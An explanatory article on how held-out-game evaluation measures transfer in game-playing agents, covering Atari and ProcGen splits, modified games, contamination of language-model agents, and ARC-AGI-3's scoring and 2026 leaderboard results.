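# Testing game-playing agents on unseen games: how held-out-game evaluation measures transfer

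## What it means to test an agent on games it has not played

Held-out-game evaluation tests whether a game-playing program has learned anything it can use outside the games it trained on. Researchers train the program on some games and score it on others that they kept out of training, called held-out games. If it plays the held-out games better than it could have without its earlier training, researchers call this transfer or generalisation.

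Testing an agent on games it has not played follows the ordinary machine-learning practice of testing a system on data it was not trained on, since testing it on its training data makes it look much better than it is. Games complicate this because "a game it has not played" can mean several different things, and because a score of 500 in one game has no fixed relation to a score of 500 in another.

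### Agents, policies and returns

In Freeway, an Atari 2600 game, the player moves a chicken across several lanes of traffic. Each crossing earns a point and returns the chicken to the bottom of the screen. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back. The game ends when time runs out.

A program that plays Freeway is an agent. At each step it receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and chooses an action, such as a joystick movement. The game then produces a new picture and a reward, usually the change in score. One play from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return. In Freeway the return is the number of crossings. Random joystick movements score close to zero, and a well-trained agent scores more than 30.

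The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action based on what the agent observes. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase returns. The starting weights and exploratory moves involve chance, so training twice on the same game produces two different policies. Each independent training is called a run.

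Training runs can differ a great deal. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained agents with DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, on a harder version of Freeway. Their five runs averaged 4.8 crossings with a standard deviation of 9.3. Since Freeway scores can't fall below zero, one run probably learned to cross the road while the rest hardly did.

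### Two test beds: the ALE and ProcGen

The Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, lets programs play Atari 2600 games through an emulator. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, offered it as a test of general competence. They wanted varied, interesting games designed by outsiders, so that no researcher could shape the test to suit a method. In every game, the agent sees a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high, chooses from the same 18 actions, and receives a reward derived from the score. The original games started the same way every time and responded identically to identical inputs, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator randomly repeat the agent's previous action instead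 of carrying out the new one.

ProcGen tests for memorisation more directly. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced 16 Atari-style games, each with a program that can generate a practically unlimited number of levels. All 16 use 64-by-64-pixel colour images and 15 actions. Researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels (the recommended number is 500 at the hard setting and 200 at the easy one) and test it on levels outside that set. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

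### Three meanings of "unseen"

An agent can be tested on new levels of a known game, where the rules, controls and goal stay the hold same but the layout changes. Good play on new levels shows that the agent has learned more than particular layouts, which a high training score cannot show. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels in each game, roughly the situation in the ALE. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. Their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the levels, because they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

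A paper with "unseen" in its title may test agents on new variations of games whose rules were available to them. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, whose subtitle ends "on Unseen Games", used 20 unpublished games. Language models received each game's source code and wrote players for it, which were then scored on new levels, graphics and starting positions within the same game. Lehmann states this openly and leaves games with undisclosed rules to future work. Networks trained in the usual way on the levels shown to the language models solved at most 11% of episodes on held-out levels. Changing only the graphics lowered their scores by 34 to 79 percentage points on levels they had trained on.

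An unseen game can be a modified version of a known one, such as the alternative modes included on many Atari cartridges. In Freeway's mode 4, the vehicles look the same as in the default mode, but some of them speed up and slow down. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default mode, where it averaged 31.4 crossings, then tested the same policy in mode 4, where it averaged 15.8. Agents trained from scratch in mode 4 for the same number of frames averaged 29.9, so DQN could learn to play that mode well. A test like this can distinguish a policy that responds to the traffic from one tuned to the traffic's usual timing.

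A lower score in a modified game may only mean that the game got harder, so Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used mostly modifications that made the games easier. They stopped the cars in Freeway, and in Pong they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. People who had practised the original games improved on 13 of 15 modified games. IMPALA, the deep-learning agent least affected by the changes, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Agents do worse in the modified Pong because they often learn to follow the opponent's paddle, which normally tracks the ball, and they lose that cue when the paddle stops.

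I would not read the human comparison too literally, though.

The participants could adapt during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The result is strong evidence about what the agents had learned, but weaker evidence about how far they trail people who cannot adapt.

**A different game.** In this kind of test, researchers leave a whole game out of training. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network on 41 Atari games and held out five: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. Success on a held-out game could show that an agent reuses something it learned from other games, perhaps visual features or a skill such as aiming or dodging, but the score alone does not show which. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, point out that an agent may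 do well through familiar navigation or object-handling skills, without working out any unfamiliar rules. Much depends on how closely the held-out game resembles the training games. Space Invaders and Demon Attack both put a spaceship at the bottom of the screen and send enemies down towards it, so an agent trained on one has had useful practice for the other. This is the reason for distinguishing near games, which are new examples of a familiar kind, from far games, whose task is itself new.

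These categories are not ordered by difficulty, because a new mode can change a game's rules considerably, while two separate titles may share their controls and most of their objectives.

### Why success on 57 games is not transfer

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. The strongest earlier agents had beaten it on 51 and 52. The result is impressive evidence that the learning algorithm is general. The same method handled Skiing, where the reward arrives only at the end, and Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need hundreds of actions to find its first reward.

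But the algorithm trained separately on each game, producing 57 sets of weights, and the network that learned Skiing never played Montezuma's Revenge. The results therefore don't show whether learning one would help with the other. Similarly, if a teaching method worked for French, algebra and the violin with a different pupil each time, we would know that the method was good but not whether violinists pick up algebra faster.

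The ALE's original purpose makes it easy to confuse generality with transfer. Bellemare and colleagues wanted algorithms that could handle many games without game-specific tailoring, and Agent57 is general in that sense. Luo and colleagues distinguish this from transfer, which is a claim about a trained policy, and add that good scores on held-out levels do not establish transfer between games either.

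### From held-out tuning to held-out play

The ALE had held-out games from the start, but they tested whether the researchers' design choices carried over to new games. Bellemare and colleagues used five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) to choose settings such as the learning rate and to refine their designs. For testing, they drew 50 more at random from 123 eligible titles. Agents still trained on each test game for 5,000 episodes before playing 500 scored episodes with learning switched off. At least one method failed this test. DISCO, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the others.

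Not all later researchers followed this practice. Machado and colleagues found that some chose settings using the entire suite and others tuned them for each game.

Meanwhile, other researchers began to reuse the trained weights themselves across games. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) observed that a DQN network learns only one game, even though some games, such as Pong and Breakout, are clearly similar. They trained a single network to imitate expert networks on several games, then started from its weights to learn a new game, and found that this could speed up learning considerably. Lee and colleagues extended the approach to 41 training games, with further training on each of five held-out games. More recent agents such as SIMA 2 and NitroGen share one policy across collections of commercial video games. Sharing weights makes it possible to test for transfer, but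 showing that transfer occurred still requires a score on a game outside the collection.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory trains two agents, A and B, on the same forty games and holds out three others, called Orchard, Harbour and Comet. The test is zero-shot because neither agent sees demonstrations from the held-out games or updates its weights on them. The laboratory trains each agent five times, has each trained version play each held-out game 100 times, and averages the returns.

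It needs two more numbers per game. One is the random floor, the average return from random actions under the same conditions. The other is a reference score, in this case the average of a practised human player. The normalised score is then

(agent − random) / (reference − random),

so that random play comes out at 0 and the human at 1. For agent A on Orchard, that is (700 − 200) / (1,200 − 200), or 0.50.

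| Game | Random | Human | A, raw | B, raw | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Orchard | 200 | 1,200 | 700 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Harbour | 2 | 22 | 4 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Comet | 5,000 | 25,000 | 17,000 | 11,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average | | | 5,901 | 3,839 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

A wins comfortably on raw scores, but only because Comet's scores run into the thousands and outweigh those from the other two games. B leads on normalised scores, 0.47 to 0.40, and the laboratory might announce that B generalises better. Yet A is ahead on two of the three games, and without Harbour it would lead by 0.55 to 0.30.

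Suppose B's five runs on Harbour scored 2, 2, 28, 29 and 29. Two of them did no better than random play, so the announcement is based on three successful training runs and one game. A reader who saw only the two averages could not know this.

### What to ask of an average score

- What exactly did the researchers hold out: levels, a version of a game, or the whole game? Did any part of the agent meet it anyway? SIMA, the predecessor of SIMA 2, had visual components that trained on images from some of its held-out games, as Luo and colleagues note.
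- Did one set of weights play all the games, or did each game get its own?
- What did the agent receive from the new game before scoring began? If it practised there, how well does the same network do with the same practice and no earlier training?
- What does random play score under identical conditions?
- Who or what sets the score of 1? The human in Bellemare and colleagues' comparison was a beginner who had never played Atari games, averaged over five episodes.
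- Does one game carry the result? In that same study, one method looked far better than its rivals on average entirely because of Zaxxon.
- How many runs stand behind each number? Training was so expensive for Lee and colleagues that they evaluated only one.

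## Choosing which games to hold out

A score on held-out games is evidence of how an agent would perform on similar games, so the choice of games determines what success on them would show. Researchers have to decide which pool to draw from, which games to exclude from it, how many to keep out of training, and how different the held-out games should be from the training games. Published papers nearly always list the games but often omit the reasons for choosing them.

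### The pool

The pool from which test games are drawn should match the claim being tested. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes games as a test of general intelligence, so its pool is every game that people have designed, or could design, for people to play. That pool is infinite, and the paper describes its own set of games as a very small first step towards covering it. Bellemare and colleagues' pool of 123 eligible Atari titles was far narrower, but they drew their 50 test games from it at random, so their results can be used to estimate performance on the other 73.

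Most later researchers picked their test games by hand. Low scores on hand-picked games can still show that an agent is bad, but the average score is not an estimate of how the agent would do on Atari games in general, let alone on all video games.

Relying only on standard research games also risks overfitting and selection bias, according to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). The paper describes a search in which language models write game-playing algorithms, and it tests the winning algorithm on 19 held-out games from OpenSpiel, a research library made up largely of board and card games. Although its test suite spans eight structural categories, the paper adds games written for the purpose because of these risks.

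### Filtering out hard games

Lee and colleagues trained their agent on recordings of DQN learning to play Atari, using only the 46 games on which DQN clearly beat random play. Such a filter makes sense because recordings of games DQN never learned contain little good play to imitate, and because a game on which every agent scores zero can't show which agents are better. In *Read to Play (R2-Play)*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their agent illustrated instructions for each game and kept some very hard games in the training set. All five agents they compared scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Elevator Action.

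However, the filter also narrows the claim from "transfers to new Atari games" to "transfers to new Atari games that DQN can learn". The games most likely to drop out are those with rare rewards, where an agent acting at random almost never scores. Knowledge from elsewhere, such as knowing that keys open doors and ladders lead somewhere, might help most in those games. The filter could therefore hide an agent's worst weakness or, less probably, its greatest advantage. Researchers can address this with little extra work by naming the excluded games and reporting any scores on them separately.

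Lee and colleagues decided which games were "hard" from an older agent's results, which they could not influence. If they had instead dropped the games on which their own agent failed, the remaining scores would mean very little.

In *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024) could not train their agent, JOWA, on every game, so they selected 20 with the same mix of difficulty as a larger set: nine easy, nine medium and two hard. They used both hard games, Atlantis and Berzerk, for training and held out one easy game and four medium ones, so JOWA's transfer results cover no hard games. The difficulty labels are a rough guide, however, since every agent in the paper's main comparison beat the human score on Atlantis.

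### How many to hold out

The table compares six splits, two of which reuse earlier lists of test games. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) uses Lee and colleagues' five games, and *MHWA* (2026), which presents a smaller agent built on JOWA's design, uses Cheng and colleagues' five. The last split comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether an agent could improve at a new game by looking up its own earlier attempts.

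| Split | Training games | Held-out games | Reason for the choice |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 41 | 5: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders, Star Gunner | To cover different types of game |
| Kumar and colleagues | 40 | The same 5 | To follow Lee and colleagues' test |
| Jin and colleagues | 37 | 10: Berzerk, Breakout, Defender, Demon Attack, Frostbite, Hero, Ice Hockey, Phoenix, Pooyan, Private Eye | None stated |
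| Cheng and colleagues | 15 | 5: Gravitar, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Robotank, Yars' Revenge | Difficulty mix for the pool of 20; none stated for the 5 |
| *MHWA* | 14 | The same 5 as Cheng and colleagues | To follow their test |
| Schmied and colleagues | 12 | 4 ProcGen games | To test on whole games, not only new levels |

Four or five games is a small sample. If pre-training does nothing, the pre-trained agent and its from-scratch control are equally likely to do better on each held-out game. The pre-trained agent would still beat the control on four out of four games one time in 16, and on five out of five one time in 32. With ten games, it would beat the control on at least nine only about 1% of the time. A count of wins on four games can never be strong evidence, though large margins can make a short list more convincing than these odds suggest.

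Holding out more games leaves fewer to learn from. Jin and colleagues trained their agent on 10, 20 and then 37 games and tested it each time on the same ten unseen games. Its average score rose from 0.25 to 0.30 to 0.47 on their scale, which runs from −1 to 1. The larger training sets also contained more data in total, but adding data without adding games helped much less on unseen games, so the number of games probably mattered in itself. Scores in Private Eye and Berzerk, however, fell at each step.

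Holding out ten games seems more defensible than holding out five when the pool has 40 or 50. A pool of 16 or 20 is too small for any single split to leave enough games for both training and testing.

### Near and far games

Researchers usually judge whether a held-out game is close to the training games or far from them by its genre and mechanics. They compare what the player controls, how things move, what earns points and what ends the game. By these criteria, Demon Attack is close to Space Invaders, and Pong is far from both because the player returns a ball and doesn't shoot.

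Lee and colleagues instead used genre to describe their held-out games, which covered mazes (Alien and Ms. Pac-Man), ball tracking (Pong), vertical shooting (Space Invaders) and horizontal shooting (Star Gunner). These games differ from one another, but each could still closely resemble a training game, so each needs a separate comparison with the most similar game in the training set.

All 15 of JOWA's training games involve shooting. So do three of its five held-out games, Gravitar, Robotank and Yars' Revenge, although Robotank puts the player inside a tank and Gravitar makes the player steer against gravity. The other two, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, involve no shooting. An average over all five combines transfer to other shooting games with transfer to games without shooting, so reporting the two groups separately would be more informative.

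The distance between training and test games can also change while the test games stay the same. Among JOWA's training games, the closest to Ms. Pac-Man is probably Berzerk, in which the player runs through mazes, though it also involves shooting robots. *MHWA* kept the same five test games but trained without Berzerk, which was missing from the available data, so Ms. Pac-Man is arguably slightly farther from its training games. Even that difference is uncertain, because MHWA reused the component that JOWA had trained to turn screen images into codes, and Berzerk images may have influenced that component.

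Researchers also differ on which games count as far from the training games. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason about opponents, uses "out-of-distribution" for Connect Four after training on Tic-Tac-Toe, and for Leduc poker after training on the simpler Kuhn poker. The new games are harder, but most readers would call them near, because both board games are about making a line and both card games are about betting on a hidden card.

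An agent can score poorly on a held-out game even after training on similar ones. Jin and colleagues trained on Space Invaders and Assault, among other games, yet none of their five agents scored more than 150 in the similar game Demon Attack. Cheng and colleagues report a score of 152 for random play in that game. The two groups may have tested under different conditions, but these results show little sign that training on the similar games helped.

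### Can distance be measured?

Judgements of genre are hard to check, so a rule or a number would be more useful. *LeAct* (2026), on teaching language models to reason from experts' moves, uses three kinds of hold-out. In Flop Hold'em, a form of poker, it withholds randomly chosen decision points. In an enlarged version of Leduc poker, it withholds card ranks, training on 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and testing on 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. In BuilderBench, it withholds whole tasks. Anyone can verify that a rank was absent from training, but that does not make the test demanding. Four of the five new ranks lie between two familiar ones, so an agent that has learned that higher cards are better can infer where they rank.

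For whole games, the most direct measure is transfer between pairs. Researchers can train an agent on game A, continue its training on game B, and compare it with an agent that started fresh on B. Repeating this for every ordered pair shows which games help with which. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 2,070 for 46 games, before any repeated runs. The results may also depend on the learning algorithm and on the direction of transfer, since A can help with B more than B helps with A. The measure can also lead to circular reasoning. If researchers define near games as those to which an agent transfers, they learn nothing by finding that it transfers better to near games, unless they used a different agent to measure the distances.

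Cheaper measures compare the games' pictures, actions or rewards. Each can mislead:

- **Pictures.** Freeway's mode 4 looks like the default mode but halved DQN's score, while Lehmann's networks lost heavily when only the graphics changed.
- **Actions.** Pong has six available actions. So do Space Invaders, Demon Attack and Carnival, which are about something else entirely.
- **Rewards.** Two games can pay out equally often for unrelated achievements. Many agents also train on rewards reduced to −1, 0 or 1, which removes most of the difference between games.

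Another way to measure how similar games are is to compare how a trained network processes them. Parts of MHWA's network consist of four sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of input to two of them. *MHWA* records how often each of six games uses each expert, then ranks the 15 possible pairs of games by how similar their usage is. Assault and Phoenix rank as the closest pair, which fits their shared genre, since both are vertical space shooters. When the network was retrained to use one expert at a time instead of two, the agent kept 96% of its score, but the same pair dropped to 14th. Because the ranking can change this much between two versions of an agent that play almost equally well, it can't yet be treated as a measure of similarity between the games themselves.

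None of the papers in the table above tests a distance measure against transfer. A test would fix the measure in advance, use it to predict which held-out games a new agent will learn most easily, and compare the predictions with the results. It should also compare the measure with a person's genre labels, since a measure that predicts no better than the labels adds little. Until a measure passes such a test, I'd trust written reasons for each judgement more than a similarity score.

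### What modified games show

Modified games avoid part of this problem, because the researchers know exactly what they changed. Kumar and colleagues followed Farebrother and colleagues in using alternative modes of games, choosing three games from their training set. Freeway's mode 1 adds buses and faster traffic, the Hero mode starts the player at level 5, and Breakout's mode 12 hides the bricks except just after the ball hits one.

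Their experiment also shows why near and far results should be kept separate. After limited practice in each new mode, the agent pre-trained on 40 games did much better than the same network without pre-training. Similar practice on an entirely new game, Space Invaders, did not work well for any of the pre-trained networks the researchers tried. One game is weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that testing on new modes is a poor substitute for testing on new games.

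Blüml and colleagues made their simplified games with HackAtari, a tool that offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. They had no access to the games' source code, so the tool edits the console's memory while a game is running. To freeze the opponent in Pong, for example, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, overwrites the opponent's position with the previous one.

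The researchers tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. (The paper gives the total number of variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another.) They used three training runs per agent and 30 episodes per evaluation. Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score overall. SCoBots lost the least, about 20%. These agents receive a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels, and they choose actions with decision trees. Colour changes hardly affected agents that work from objects, but most gameplay changes did affect them. This suggests that many failures come from what the agents had learned to do, and not just from how they perceive the game.

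For the comparison with people, the researchers used one variation from each of 15 games. It is unclear whether 128 or 134 people took part. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes, and then played the variation for another 15. People did notably worse on only one variation, a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suggest this was due to fatigue or a habit of following safe routes that no longer existed.

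The researchers chose 15 variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do as well or better. This is a reasonable way to show that agents can fail at easier games, but it cannot show how often they fail, because the agents' failures helped determine the test set. The same limit applies to IMPALA's large losses on most of the 15 games. The broader set of 17 games gives a fairer picture, and IMPALA's average on the modified versions of those games stayed above the expert human level despite its losses.

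### Three faults and how to spot them

A held-out game may closely resemble one in the training set. Jin and colleagues held out Phoenix, Demon Attack and Pooyan while training on Space Invaders, Assault and Carnival, and all six are shooting games with a good deal in common. This is a fault only if the paper presents the test as far transfer, and readers can usually spot it by comparing the training games with the held-out games. A paper that names its held-out games but not its training games is reason for suspicion. The fix is to keep similar games on the same side of the split, as Lee and colleagues did by holding out both Alien and Ms. Pac-Man. If a similar game is already in the training set, retraining without it would show how much it contributed.

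Researchers can tune an agent's settings on held-out games without training the final agent on them. Kumar and colleagues ran small experiments to decide whether to normalise their network's internal features (force them to a standard size), using games that included Pong and Space Invaders, both from their held-out set. Normalisation helped, so they used it in all their main experiments. It helped at every network size they tried and is a fairly generic technique, so the advantage it gave on those two games was probably small. Still, their held-out results include games that influenced the agent's design.

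A more common form is to use the held-out scores to decide when to stop training. Cheng and colleagues trained each agent further on each held-out game and reported the snapshot with the highest score. Each score includes some luck, so the highest is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 100 throughout, and each measurement is typically off by 10. The best of ten independent measurements will be about 115. Cheng and colleagues treated all the agents they compared this way, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves. But their from-scratch control trained for ten times as many steps as the others, so there may have been more snapshots of it to choose from.

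Phrases such as "best checkpoint" and "highest score during fine-tuning" usually signal that researchers chose a checkpoint by the same scores they report. They can avoid this by using a third group of games for tuning and for choosing when to stop, and never for the final result. The original ALE study used five games this way. Without extra games, researchers can fix the number of training steps in advance and score the last checkpoint, or choose a checkpoint with one set of episodes and score it on fresh ones.

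Reusing one split for years lets researchers compare a new agent with published results without retraining the old agents. *MHWA* could compare its agent with JOWA only because it kept the same five games. But researchers also read which ideas worked on those games, build on them, and are more likely to publish when their own agents score well on the same games. After several rounds, the field has in effect tuned its methods to Gravitar, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Robotank and Yars' Revenge, even if every team behaved properly.

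Nobody has shown that this has inflated scores on either of the reused Atari splits, and with so few papers per split the effect may still be small. A simple check is to run the old and new agents on several games that neither paper used. If the new agent's lead disappears on those games, the improvement may have been specific to the reused split.

An agent trained under one published split has often already trained on test games from another, so a fair comparison may require retraining it. For example, JOWA trains on Space Invaders and Star Gunner, which Lee and colleagues use as test games, and on Phoenix, Demon Attack and Berzerk, which Jin and colleagues use as test games.

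### Fixed and rotating splits

All the splits in the table are fixed, so the same games stay out of training throughout. Researchers can instead rotate the held-out games using k-fold testing. They divide the pool into k groups, train on all but one, test on the remaining group, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. In the extreme case, each group contains one game, which requires as many training runs as there are games.

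Rotation is attractive for small pools because it produces more test results. JOWA's 20 games yield five results under a fixed split and 20 under a rotating one. Rotation also removes any suspicion that the researchers picked five convenient games, and it shows which games are hard to transfer to.

The main objection to holding out each game in turn is the computing time. Training MHWA takes 21.6 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day). Its 19 games could be split into five groups of three or four, and training once with each group held out would take about 108 GPU-days. Holding out one game at a time would take about 410. The researchers trained three times on a single split, which took about 65 GPU-days. Five-fold testing would have taken less than twice as long and produced held-out results for 19 games instead of five. But with only one run per group, they couldn't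 have told whether a low score came from a difficult game or an unlucky training run.

Leaving out one game at a time also tends to measure near transfer. When Space Invaders is held out, Demon Attack, Phoenix and Assault are still in the training set. To measure far transfer, the groups should follow genre, so that all the vertical shooters are held out together. This makes the test harder and the groups uneven, and someone again has to decide what counts as a genre.

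Rotating the held-out group tests a training method, because researchers train a separate network for each group, whereas a fixed split can test the one network that a laboratory plans to release. The networks are also not independent, since with five equal groups any two of them share three-quarters of their training games. If researchers adjust their settings after looking at the results for all the groups, none of the games is really held out.

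The best approach for a laboratory with enough resources is probably to rotate which games it holds out from most of the pool while developing the method, then run the finished agent once on a small set of games that nobody on the team has used. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of purpose-built games, has both public and private games. A team working with Atari can't keep the games secret, but before it trains anything, it can publish its list of final test games, with a near or far label and a reason for each.

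## Building new games when old ones may be known

If an agent learns only from recordings of Atari games, researchers can make Pong unseen by leaving it out of the recordings. That is not enough for an agent built on a language model, because material about Pong may have been in the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of the model's training. Researchers call this problem contamination. Companies train these models on a large share of the public web, which includes Pong guides, source code for many copies of the game, and logs of people and programs playing it. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model's training data included any of this, because companies rarely publish that data.

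ViGaL (2025) took a model that could already process text and images, trained it further on Snake and a game about rotating objects, and then tested it on Atari games. The Atari games were "out-of-distribution" for this last stage of training, but they were probably not new to the underlying model, since people have been writing about them online for decades.

The test is still useful if it compares the model before and after the game training. Both versions had the same pre-training, so web data alone can't explain an improvement. But the extra training may have helped the model use what it already knew about Atari, and its final score doesn't estimate how it would do in a game nobody has written about.

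Researchers can instead test a model on games released after its training data ends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the training cutoff for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges, but guides to the first Slay the Spire may have helped. The game will also be new only to models trained before its release. A stricter approach is to write games that resemble nothing on the web and keep most of them secret.

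### Writing games that nobody has played

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games that the foundation's own studio made for this purpose. Each game is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most seven actions and receives no instructions, so working out the goal is part of the test. Nothing changes on the screen until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

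The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They relied on what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They also compared the games with each other, and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. Other researchers can repeat this check more easily than a judgement about genre, although the result depends on how well the programs are written.

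The foundation divides the games into three sets:

- **Public:** 25 games that anyone can play, which demonstrate the format.
- **Semi-private:** 55 games for testing commercial models. The foundation has to send these games to the companies' servers, so there is a small risk of a leak.
- **Fully private:** 55 games for a competition in which the agents run without internet access.

The public games are deliberately easier, and the hidden ones mostly use different mechanics. A score on the public set is therefore a poor guide to performance on the hidden sets, even if nothing has leaked.

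The foundation had reason to make the sets so different. Its earlier puzzles represented coloured squares as numbers. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were in the training data, though it doesn't show that the private ones were. But if the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a company can prepare a model for them by generating millions of similar puzzles and training it on those.

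### The human baseline

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. They came to a test centre in San Francisco and received $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level the first time they played it.

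This is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. The statement does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if their number is even), so people who got stuck don't affect it. On hard levels, the baseline therefore represents the better players. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, on a scale where matching the baseline on every level earns 100%.

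### Turning actions into a score

For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / agent actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. An uncompleted level scores zero. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason or run its own simulations between moves for any length of time.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. This is because the first level serves as a tutorial, and an agent may get through it by luck. The table works through an invented game with five levels, the number in the foundation's own example. (The real public games have six to ten.)

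| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.81 out of a possible 15, so the agent scores about 45% for the game. The overall benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

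An agent that needs fewer actions than the human baseline can score up to 115% on a level. Without this cap, an agent that exploited a bug to finish a 20-action level in two actions would score 10,000%. The foundation's text gives the cap as 115%, but its formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow about 132%. A second cap limits the score for a game to the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15, or 67%, in the example above.

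An agent can get a perfect score without matching people on every level. For example, an agent that scores 115% on the first four levels and 70% on the fifth still gets 100% for the game.

Squaring the efficiency ratio makes differences between agents look larger. If two agents complete every level, one with 1.25 times the human number of actions and the other with 2.5 times, they score 64% and 16%. The first seems four times as good, although it is only twice as efficient.

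Squaring also favours uneven agents. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people in every game scores 25%, while one that matches people in half the games and fails completely in the rest scores 50%. Without squaring, both would score 50%. The foundation chose to square because it thought half credit was too generous for taking twice as many actions. That choice is defensible, but it is a reason to report the share of levels completed alongside the score.

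Official tests also stop an agent once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The agent that needed 100 actions for a 10-action level would be stopped at 50 and score nothing. The foundation considers the effect negligible because such slow play would score at most 4% on the level anyway, but an agent stopped early also cannot attempt later levels, which carry more weight.

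### Results on the hidden games

A language model needs software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends it each screen, stores the history and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two kinds. The standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses the model company's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Of the two, the standard harness comes closer to testing the model alone.

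The table gives scores on the 55 semi-private games.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

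The dates after March come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard-harness scores for the last three models, taken from results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is almost certainly an adapter score, since the model scored only 81.2% with the standard harness. The harness for Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1%, from 10 November, is also unlabeled.

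Scores can be compared only within a column. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage did this too. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for models released two months apart.

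The harness can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The best adapter scores, however, are now too close to 100% to separate the models. For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort.

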